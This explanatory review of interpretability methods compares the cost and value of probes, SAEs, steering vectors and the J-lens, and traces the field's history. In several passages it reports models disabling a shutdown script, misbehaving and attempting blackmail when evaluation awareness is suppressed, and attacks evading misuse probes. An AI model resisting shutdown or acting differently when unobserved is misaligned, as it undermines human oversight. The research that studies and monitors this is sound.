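Entries marked "published" come from research papers. The rest are operation counts calculated for the 8-billion-parameter model. The entries for prompts assume 14 tokens, those for probes assume 200,000 tokens of examples, and those for steering vectors assume 14,400 tokens of examples.

| Approach | One-off training | Each question | Each token in use | Main labour |
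|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | $3 \times 10^{15}$ per concept | 8,000 | Labelled examples |
| Steering vector | None | $2 \times 10^{14}$ per concept | 4,000 | Contrasting examples |
| SAE at one layer | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $2 \times 10^{11}$ per prompt | 1.1 billion, or 8,000 for one latent | Labelling latents |
| SAEs at all layers | $1.8 \times 10^{21}$; published: over 20% of GPT-3's training compute for more than 2,000 SAEs | $7 \times 10^{11}$ per prompt | 34 billion | Labelling latents |
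| Transcoders and attribution graphs | $3 \times 10^{20}$; published: 3 GPU-hours per layer for a smaller model | $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ per prompt | Rarely used this way | Reading graphs |
| CLT and attribution graphs | $2 \times 10^{21}$, without shortcuts | Similar to transcoders | Rarely used this way | Reading graphs |
| Patching every edge | None | $4 \times 10^{17}$ per prompt | Does not apply | Finding each part's role |
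| Attribution patching | None | $9 \times 10^{11}$ per prompt | Does not apply | Finding each part's role |
| Neuron circuits | None | $4 \times 10^{11}$ per prompt | Does not apply | Describing neurons |
| Alignment map (DAS) | None | $4 \times 10^{18}$ per variable | Does not apply | Proposing algorithms |
| Parameter decomposition | At least $6 \times 10^{20}$; published: 13.1 billion tokens for a 67-million-parameter model | Similar to attribution patching, plus pruning | Does not apply | Labelling parts and tracing circuits |

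### When an SAE repays its training

Researchers can reuse a dictionary and its labels for every later question about the same layer of the same model. By contrast, a probe covers one concept, an alignment map one variable and an attribution graph one prompt. Whether a dictionary is worth its cost therefore depends on how often people use it. If $F$ is the fixed cost and $s$ is the saving per question compared with the next best method, the dictionary breaks even after

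$$n = \frac{F}{s}$$

questions. In computation alone, the SAE does badly. Suppose it already has a correct, labelled latent for every concept that someone wants to detect, so that each question saves the full $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations of preparing a probe. It would still need about 56,000 questions to repay $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

The answer changes if the SAE saves labour. If a GPU performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, training the SAE costs about $375. At one cent per automatic label, labelling all its latents costs about $1,300. If the SAE then saves one hour per question for a researcher whose time costs $100 an hour, it breaks even after 17 questions. Under the same assumptions, Gemma Scope would cost about $130,000 to train, plus $300,000 to label the 30 million latents in its main release, and would break even after about 4,300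 questions. That is a lot for one team, though the users of a public resource could plausibly ask that many.

The result depends mostly on whether the SAE saves any time. The comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that it usually does not when the researcher can already name the concept. In that case $s$ is zero or negative, and using the SAE for more questions never makes up for the training. An SAE is more likely to save time when researchers would otherwise spend hours generating hypotheses about unknown concepts.

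A dictionary also loses much of its value when researchers move on to another model. McDougall and colleagues reduced the training needed for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by starting from the dictionaries for the original versions. For an unrelated model, researchers have to repeat most of the initial work. A suite of dictionaries can therefore be worth building for an open model that hundreds of people study for years, even if it would be a poor investment for a company that replaces its model every few months.

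## The case for cheap techniques that work within one forward pass

Probes and steering vectors are cheap enough to prepare afresh for every new model, and some researchers argue that work on model internals should usually start with them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many uses, such as watching for misuse, need a signal on every token.
2. Methods that explain a model's computation are too slow to provide one.
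3. Where researchers have compared them, simple methods have matched or beaten elaborate ones.
4. A researcher with a new problem should therefore try simple methods first.

Engineers who build monitors for deployed models make the first two points. The other two come chiefly from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, in the December 2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Under the team's rule of "method minimalism", a researcher starts with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops something more complex only if these fail. The rule sets the order in which to try methods and doesn't exclude any. For example, the team would treat attribution graphs as a standard tool where someone has already trained the transcoders.

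One of the team's examples used no internals at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, learned that its computer would shut down before it finished, and sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the problems, the model always complied. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even then.)

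The team reached this position partly through its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, and later concluded that this had taught it little about whether they were useful. It learned more by testing them on concrete tasks. The team now wants every project to be validated on a "proxy task", a measurable stand-in for a problem that will matter in future models, and it would judge attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks in the same way.

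### Probes that read every token

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reuses activations that Gemini has already computed, whereas having a second language model of similar ability read every request could double the cost of running the service. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

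A probe gives one score per token, and a prompt to Gemini can contain a million tokens, so the researchers needed a way to pool the scores. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 belong to a harmful request and score 5, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score would catch the request, but a single stray 5 in a harmless prompt would also set off the alarm. Averaging over every window of ten tokens and taking the highest average avoids both problems in this example. The harmful request still scores 5, and the harmless prompt with one stray 5 scores only −0.4.

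An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily:

$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}\,(v^\top y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}}$$

Here $y_j$ is the processed activation at token $j$, $q$ determines the token's weight, and $v$ determines its score. If each harmful token gets 55 times the weight of an ordinary one, 20 harmful tokens get 86% of the total weight in a 200-token prompt but only 0.1% in a million-token prompt. A probe that works well on short prompts can therefore fail on long ones.

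The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes such a weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest. The table compares this probe with other methods, and its last column combines errors on nine datasets, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Method | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
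|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest score instead of average | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The selected probe, trained only on short prompts, did slightly worse overall than Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave a similar error but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Taking the highest average over windows came from a 2025 study by McKenzie and colleagues, who used probes to detect high-stakes conversations and passed some of them to a more expensive model.

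### Deferring uncertain cases

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model by setting two thresholds. They use the probe's classification when its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and the language model's when the score is in between. Almost all the compute goes to the language model, so if prompts are of similar length, sending it 2% of them, for example, takes about a fiftieth as much compute as sending it all of them.

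Deferring about 8% of cases from the probe to Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. Deferring many more made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was more reliable than Flash on the prompts where the probe was most confident.

Neither classifier was robust against determined attackers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. For attacks spread over several turns, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%.

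By late 2026, a probe could do much better than a language model at detecting cyber misuse. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model with 23 billion parameters active per token. They set the probe and a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 to each flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, and the Kimi K3 monitor detected 72.7%.

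This probe is recurrent. It updates a small internal state at each token, so its score can reflect earlier parts of the conversation. It has about 350,000 parameters, so it needs roughly 1/65,000 as much computation as Beam. With 64 simultaneous users and one extra GPU for the probe, Beam's output slowed by only 0.6%.

The labels took far more work. Alfano and colleagues used over a million labelled passages from conversations in which AI agents used tools. A language model split each conversation into separate requests, actions and explanations, then answered a series of policy questions about each. A probe trained with only one label per conversation could not learn to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that followed it.

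The researchers replayed recorded attacks on Beam and counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. This reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had not been trying to evade this probe, so the rate could be higher against people who know about it.

### Steering a model that recognises tests

Unlike probing, steering changes the model's behaviour. The essay's main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. More realistic tests would be the usual remedy when a model recognises that it is being tested, but Google DeepMind points out that Sonnet could recognise text written by language models, which ruled out most easy ways to produce such tests. The Google DeepMind researchers also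 say that, when they were working on SAEs, they would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

The audit showed that the 0% could not be trusted, but the meaning of the 8% is less clear. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, so it contains every difference between them, and evaluation awareness may be only one of these. If another is related to misbehaviour, subtracting the vector could cause behaviour that the model would never show on its own. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it happened here. The 8% could also be too low, because steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness.

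Lindsey's team found several vectors that completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it attempt blackmail when it had the chance. Perhaps these vectors suppressed the words but not the model's recognition that it was being tested, or perhaps the vectors that did lead to blackmail had another effect as well. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same length would show how much misbehaviour comes just from disturbing the model. Choosing the vector that produces the most misbehaviour would make the measurement worthless, as the essay also warns.

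### Reading activations as words

A researcher has to choose a concept before training a probe or computing a steering vector. A lens instead translates an activation vector into words from the model's vocabulary, without labelled examples. The oldest version, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

$$\mathrm{logit\ lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

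Here $W_U$ is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its last vector into token scores. The logit lens works well only if a concept has the same direction in the middle of the model as at the end. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models.

A tuned lens corrects for the changing directions by training a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. But this training can hide intermediate steps. For the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a researcher would like to see "France" at an intermediate layer, but training pushes the map toward showing "Paris" instead.

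Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). (Shone and Dunlap used it to read what neurons write.) A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how much each entry of one vector would change with a small change in each entry of another. The J-lens averages the Jacobians from layer $\ell$ to the final layer:

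$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ at or after $t$. Including later positions lets the lens detect words the model may output later as well as the next word. Averaging over prompts removes effects that occur in only a few contexts.

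Suppose a layer stores "France" mainly in the first entry of a two-entry vector, while the final layer stores it in the second and uses the first for "the". Take the vector $h = (2,\ 0.5)$ and leave out normalisation. The logit lens scores "the" at 2 and "France" at 0.5. If the later layers usually swap the two entries, then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (0.5,\ 2)$$

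and the J-lens scores "France" at 2 and "the" at 0.5.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted, but the J-lens also showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". The readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and showed the next token in the last few.

For each prompt, fitting the lens takes one backward pass per vector entry, and the same passes fit it at every layer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, notes that ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000. For the 8-billion-parameter model used earlier, ten prompts of 128 tokens would take about $8 \times 10^{16}$ operations, roughly a two-thousandth of the computation for one layer's SAE. Scoring the whole vocabulary at one layer would take about 7% of the computation of a forward pass, similar to running a large SAE encoder,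 but checking for a single word would take only as much as running a probe.

### Swapping one word for another

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, a row of $W_U J_\ell$, so researchers can also use the lens to intervene. They measure how much of two tokens' vectors an activation contains and swap the amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" point along the first two axes, the swap changes $(3,\ 0.5,\ 2)$ into $(0.5,\ 3,\ 2)$.

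Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped in a different item that was not among its ten most likely answers. In 88% of trials, the new item rose into the top five answers.

They then tested whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. They took the average activation before the model answered "Tell me about" a given concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors, which contained only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When both were scaled to the same size, the J-lens part moved the new word into the top five in 59% of trials and the remainder did so in 5%. When the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the J-lens vectors in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

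The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so it is not very surprising that they control its answer. Swapping a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer is more informative. In the champagne example, replacing "France" with another country changes the capital in the model's answer. This resembles the experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, but doesn't require a transcoder.

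The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may just be similar, in which case swapping one would partly swap the other. The invited reviewer considers this unlikely because, in the middle layers, swapping the country worked significantly better than swapping the capital. But in the reviewer's replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for activations that can be expressed with a few J-lens vectors. They compare it to the global workspace, a proposed brain system that shares information among many processes. The evidence that models store intermediate results in J-lens directions does not depend on that comparison.

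### Corrections and failed tests

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains why an average of slopes might be a good way to read an activation. In one dimension, if $x$ follows a normal distribution, then for any reasonably smooth function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best straight-line fit. For $f(x) = x^3$ and a variance of 1, both sides equal 3. If $x$ is instead always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the line through the two points has a slope of 1. The J-lens is therefore close to the best linear readout only where activations are roughly normal or the later layers are roughly linear.

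Other researchers have tried to reduce the noise in early layers. *R-lens* computes the Jacobians with the same modified gradients that Arora and colleagues used to find neuron circuits. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, this lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 on the word "sushi", whereas the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but its advantage generally grew with model size.

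Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, add another correction with the J++ lens. They group similar activations and compute a Jacobian for each group. The lens still uses one matrix per layer, which combines these Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readouts.

Even with these corrections, the method is still limited to single tokens. Barez and colleagues point to "photo", which could be a concept by itself or the start of "photoperiodism". A word can also appear near the top of the list without being part of the J-space. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.24 between a concept's rank in the readout and its coefficient in the J-space. The coefficient was exactly zero for 90.9% of activations.

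*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better than the J-Lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, even after the researchers increased the fitting data from 30 sequences to 150. Too little data probably doesn't explain this, since ten prompts worked well elsewhere. The core findings replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B, so the J-Lens's advantage may appear only in models that do more reasoning within one forward pass.

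The lens has had mixed results as a detector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used it to predict when a specially trained model would produce a marker of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's way of scoring the readout had a median AUC of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A longer list of words raised the median to 0.717, ranging from 0.516 to 0.821 across four sets of prompts. A commenter on the invited review tested whether the lens could detect a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 and a classifier that only counted words in the transcript scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

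The reviewer expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model read suspicious search results, and the lens showed that the model had recognised a prompt injection, an attempt to control a model through instructions hidden in the text it reads. The reviewer would not have thought of that explanation on a first reading.

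The reviewer was less convinced by an experiment in which Anthropic removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" and misbehaviour increased. The intervention may only have stopped the model from writing that the situation looked like a test, and what a model writes affects what it does next. As with the steering vectors, the model may mention a test less often but still recognise one.

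### How far the premises hold

Monitoring requires a signal on every token, but most audits do not. An attribution graph that takes as much computation as thousands of forward passes is far too slow to run throughout every conversation, but it is practical for one alarming transcript. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, the essay's main example, did not depend on speed, so although it supports trying simple methods first, it does not support the claim that explanations are too slow.

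Some units from explanatory research are also fast enough for monitoring. Spanioli and David turn SAE latents into yes-or-no signals, such as whether a latent was active anywhere in the prompt, and connect a few of them with logic gates. One of their construction methods starts from an ordinary linear classifier. Suppose it gives a positive answer when

$$2b_1 + 2b_2 - 4b_3 - 1 \ge 0$$

where each $b$ is 1 if its latent was active and 0 otherwise. This is the same as the rule "$b_1$ or $b_2$, and not $b_3$". Software for designing computer chips finds such simplifications automatically, and the researchers then remove the gates that matter least.

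On 24 tasks, these rules were right 80.5% of the time on average, compared with 81.7% for a classifier that could use all 16,384 latents at one layer. But the rules could use latents from every layer and token. When Spanioli and David restricted rules built by another of their methods to the same layer and the last token, those rules fell 7.6 percentage points behind. The best probes on raw activations were more accurate, but people couldn't read their rules. Reading the logical rules exposed shortcuts in the datasets that would be hard to notice in an ordinary probe.

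Probes in general are prone to such shortcuts, because a probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks about lying. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss a model that deceives more carefully. Long prompts and rewritten attacks had already exposed gaps in the Gemini probes that short test prompts would not have revealed.

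The claim that simple methods do as well as elaborate ones rests mostly on comparisons in which researchers named the concept in advance. Google DeepMind mentions one exception among these comparisons, a study in which SAEs detected personal information better than simpler methods, though they did worse on English-only data. The essay recommends SAEs for finding unexpected concepts, and the J-lens is now an alternative that requires fewer resources. According to the invited review, an auditing agent did moderately better with the J-lens than with SAEs in some settings, but much worse on reward hacking, possibly because few single words express it.

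The advice about where to put additional effort also depends on what other researchers are doing. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether too many people already work on ambitious reverse-engineering. Its impression is that most researchers in the field prefer curiosity-driven work, but it gives no count.

### Objections to choosing research by its results

AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment on the essay that reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and a ten-year horizon steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. If the greatest advances come from open-ended curiosity, a rule that drops projects without a measurable use would discard some of the best ones early.

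The Google DeepMind team had anticipated much of this in its essay. It accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue with it, though its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team argues that researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical. It also recommends that researchers review their work after about two weeks, when they may decide to continue.

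The Sonnet 4.5 audit gives Ngo some support. It began when someone on Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. According to the essay, Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. This makes the audit good evidence for simple methods but weaker evidence for choosing the task first. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so other researchers may need more structure.

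*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* instead objects that the pragmatic approach compares researchers who work with a model's internals to people who only prompt it, even though working with internals takes extra work. The projects that survive are those that improve a metric, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The paper favors committing either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

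Google DeepMind argues that a task can measure understanding. For example, researchers can try to find a goal that someone else has hidden in a model, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. A good explanation could help a team pass either test, but a team can also pass without one. In *AuditBench*, prompting tools uncovered hidden behaviours without using activations. To learn which algorithm a model follows, researchers would still need to test its intermediate steps.

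*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that tools that take little effort to build only postpone the work of understanding until someone has to validate them. A deception probe is easy to train, but before relying on it, a developer needs to know whether it detects deception or something that usually accompanies it. Alfano and colleagues could validate their cyber misuse probe without knowing how Beam plans an attack, because experts can write clear policies and label examples of misuse. The correct label for deception, however, depends on what the model believes and intends, which may not be clear from its text.

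## Path dependence in the choice of unit

Google DeepMind's interpretability team speculated in 2025 that the field had over-invested in SAEs. One possible cause is that researchers misjudged a promising method. Another is path dependence, in which earlier choices influence later ones through sunk investment, tools and training, independently of the evidence.

Path dependence can arise even when everyone chooses sensibly. Suppose a project that starts from nothing is worth 6 with SAEs and 8 with neurons, and each earlier project with the same unit adds 0.5 by leaving behind code, trained dictionaries and experienced colleagues. If ten teams have used SAEs and none has used neurons, the next team would get 11 from SAEs and 8 from neurons. It chooses SAEs, and the team after it would get 11.5 from them. If the first ten teams had used neurons instead, the next team would get 13 from neurons.

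If researchers responded only to evidence, they would eventually reach the same unit whichever one they tried first. Nobody can rerun the history in a different order, so the evidence for path dependence is indirect, and each piece of it also has an explanation that doesn't involve path dependence.

| Possible sign of path dependence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Investment continues after contrary results | The results concern only some of the method's uses |
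| Researchers judge a method by measures that apply only to that method | A new method needs technical targets before anyone can use it |
| Tools and training favour one unit | People build tools for methods that work |
| Researchers drop an alternative before testing it properly | Early results gave them good reason to drop it |

The innocent explanations are less convincing when a decisive test would have been cheap and nobody ran it.

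### From neurons to transcoders

Researchers had real reasons to give up on neurons. The field's first large project tried to reverse-engineer InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a serious obstacle to that work. Bricken and colleagues also gave the neurons of a small language model low ratings for interpretability.

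But some of the later comparisons with SAE latents were biased against neurons because they used entries of the MLP's output instead of the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues corrected this without new technology, so someone could have done the same in the first comparisons.

The clearest sign of path dependence is the reliance on internal measures in research on SAEs. Much of this research in 2024 aimed to reduce reconstruction error at a given sparsity. This target makes sense only for a dictionary, and Korznikov and colleagues later showed that a dictionary can do fairly well on it without finding the right features. Anthropic wrote in a 2024 update that superposition had been the field's most important problem a year earlier, and that there had since been very significant progress. The four papers it cited as examples all trained SAEs.

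Checking whether SAEs were useful would have taken little compute by comparison. For the 8-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, training an SAE at one layer and ordinary probes for 113 concepts would take about 0.3% of the compute that Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope in 2024. An earlier Anthropic study had examined the question, but its baselines were too weak, and the most thorough comparisons with probes came only in 2025.

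Investment in SAEs also continued after the contrary results. Google DeepMind deprioritised SAE research in March 2025 but released Gemma Scope 2 later that year, after training more than a trillion parameters for it. This is weaker evidence of path dependence, because the team still expected SAEs to help with exploration and was providing a resource for other researchers.

The move from SAEs to transcoders looks more like ordinary problem-solving. SAEs left an MLP layer between one latent and the next, and transcoders removed that obstacle. However, researchers kept the sparsity penalty, which can lead to the unfaithful shortcuts that Olah demonstrated. They also adopted transcoders before anyone had built good circuits from neurons. Without their experience of SAEs, they might have tried neurons first.

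### Sharkey's waves and crises

Lee Sharkey, who works on parameter decomposition at Goodfire, gives a different account of this sequence in the 2025 essay *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. The essay draws on the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a mature science works within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards. Researchers solve puzzles within the paradigm until they accumulate too many unsolved problems, or anomalies. A crisis follows, and the field gradually moves to a paradigm that handles the anomalies better.

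Sharkey applies this pattern to smaller shifts, or waves. In the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers studied mostly image networks, and simply demonstrating that a network contained interpretable structure counted as a contribution. Polysemantic neurons brought on its crisis. The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition* and soon adopted SAEs. It solved some of its own puzzles, such as shrinkage, but Sharkey lists seven that remain:

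- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Researchers have no general way to identify features with several dimensions or to decide where one ends.
- The theory does not explain why features have particular geometric arrangements.
- Small dictionaries miss features, but the latents in larger dictionaries are not basic units either.
- Latents split and absorb one another, which suggests that sparsity is the wrong target.
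- It is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or attention heads, and the partial solutions do not fit together.
- Attempts to use latents for practical tasks have had mixed results.

Sharkey thinks the last of these turned discontent into a crisis when Smith and colleagues published their results on harmful requests. Parameter decomposition might start a third wave because it answers the other six, at least in theory. It makes the mechanism the basic unit and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Sharkey stresses that this is not yet a new wave.

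Researchers may keep a paradigm during a crisis because they are used to it or because nothing better exists, so Kuhn's pattern fits either path dependence or a slow response to evidence. Sharkey makes the more specific historical claim that interpretability inherited its ideas from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with neural networks. Neuroscientists mostly study neurons' activity and rarely the strengths of the connections between them. Sharkey speculates that this is partly because connection strengths are much harder to measure in a brain.

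The history only partly supports the idea that AI researchers copied their focus on activations from neuroscience. If they did, it would be a good example of path dependence, because they can read every weight exactly and so copied a limitation that doesn't apply to them. But the 2020 articles on InceptionV1 set out to explain neurons in terms of their weights, so the field did not begin by ignoring weights. Sharkey also points out that neuroscientists knew about neurons with mixed responses long before the first wave's crisis, and had used sparse coding since the 1990s. On these points, AI researchers had inherited too little from neuroscience.

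Commenters on the essay raised several objections:

- **Is it a new approach?** Adam Shai rewrote part of the essay with activations in place of parameters to show how similar parameter decomposition is to existing work. Sharkey replied that some resemblance was to be expected, since the method is meant to fix the second wave's anomalies.
- **Does it leave nothing out?** Another commenter asked what happens if researchers can explain many small components but are left with one large component that they cannot. The components would still add up to the original weights, but much of the model would remain unexplained.
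- **Did the ideas come from neuroscience?** A commenter with a background in neuroscience replied that many of them date from a time when psychology, neuroscience and AI overlapped. Switching a part off to see what happens is also a basic method in almost every science.

Sharkey concedes that the choice of history is subjective. Seen as a branch of machine learning, interpretability might not have a paradigm yet.

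### The circuit with a car and dogs

Sharkey treats polysemantic neurons as a real anomaly that superposition helped to explain. Cammarata now argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the best-known evidence for this explanation.

In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They presented it in their 2020 article *Zoom In* as an example of superposition. In their interpretation, the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Suppose that each of two dog neurons responds to a different breed and both respond to cars. A later neuron could detect a car by responding only when both are active.

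Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and that the circuit shows ordinary generalisation and composition. It was the only circuit of this kind in the article, and Cammarata has never seen another and knows of no other published example. A second famous example was a neuron that responded to both cars and cats. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata attributes this to a V shape the two share.

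The essay also reports new experiments. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks used superposition to save space, these neurons should have mixed more unrelated concepts instead.

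This is better evidence than the reinterpretation of one circuit, but it comes mainly from altered networks. For the original architecture, Cammarata relies on retraining the model and watching its least legible neurons develop, and calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* offers some contrary evidence, since it applied SAEs to the model's early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with more consistent meanings. But an SAE can also split a neuron whose functions are related, so this result does not settle the question.

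A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the concept that unites the inputs it responds to. A discussion of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Someone who did not know the concept might see an entropy detector respond both to heating and to the mixing of two gases, and conclude that it had two unrelated functions.

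Cammarata says the canonical examples convinced much of the field, but later work depended on the circuit less than this suggests. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* cites *Toy Models of Superposition* and a 2018 paper for the superposition hypothesis, which Sharkey traces to a blog post from about 2016. The toy models also provide their own evidence, but it shows only that superposition can occur in networks.

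The residual stream is another reason to keep the hypothesis. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary but only 768 entries in each vector, so the directions for its tokens have to overlap, whatever its neurons do. The circuit's more lasting effect may have been to discourage people from studying neurons, but they had other reasons to avoid them, including the low ratings from Bricken and colleagues and Cammarata's own 2023 project at OpenAI.

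Publicity and commercial interest could now draw researchers to neurons whether or not the evidence supports that choice. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year, weeks before Goodfire published its ablation experiments. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

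### Two communities

Another comment on Sharkey's essay objected that its history left out research on explainable AI and causal discovery, which had already dealt with many of the same problems. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a similar divide among researchers who study language models.

Academics in natural language processing were analysing the internals of neural networks by 2016 and had a popular workshop for this work by 2018. Mechanistic interpretability began separately, in computer vision. Olah coined the term to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. When Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, the group's aims largely continued those of the existing field, but the two communities hardly interacted. Until mid-2023, the newer community shared most of its work on forums and chat servers and at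 invitation-only workshops. Some of its members opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities.

Causal abstraction developed from formal theories of causation and the academic study of language. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of activation patching on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Geiger and colleagues. A popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability attributed it to a later paper.

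To researchers on this side of the divide, SAE research seemed to repeat an old mistake. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that SAEs inherit many of the weaknesses of probes, including the lack of causal grounding, and cite proposals to validate latents by intervention. They list 11 works that followed up on the promising SAE results of Bricken and colleagues. This criticism is fair for much of the work on reconstruction and sparsity, but not for all SAE research. Marks and colleagues, for example, tested latents by removing them, and circuit researchers in the same community had relied on interventions from the start.

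Saphra and Wiegreffe also give the best evidence that the training of new researchers favoured one community. Popular guides covered the literature only from 2021 or 2022 onward, so newcomers could easily miss earlier work. A mentoring programme in AI safety brought in many people from outside machine learning, and charities gave millions of dollars in grants. Newcomers were therefore more likely to learn about SAEs than about causal abstraction, regardless of the merits of each.

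Researchers kept working on causal abstraction, however. They introduced distributed alignment search in 2023, the same year as the founding papers on SAEs, and continued to develop it. Researchers who take this approach have their own habits, such as searching for linear subspaces and choosing tasks for which someone can write down an algorithm.

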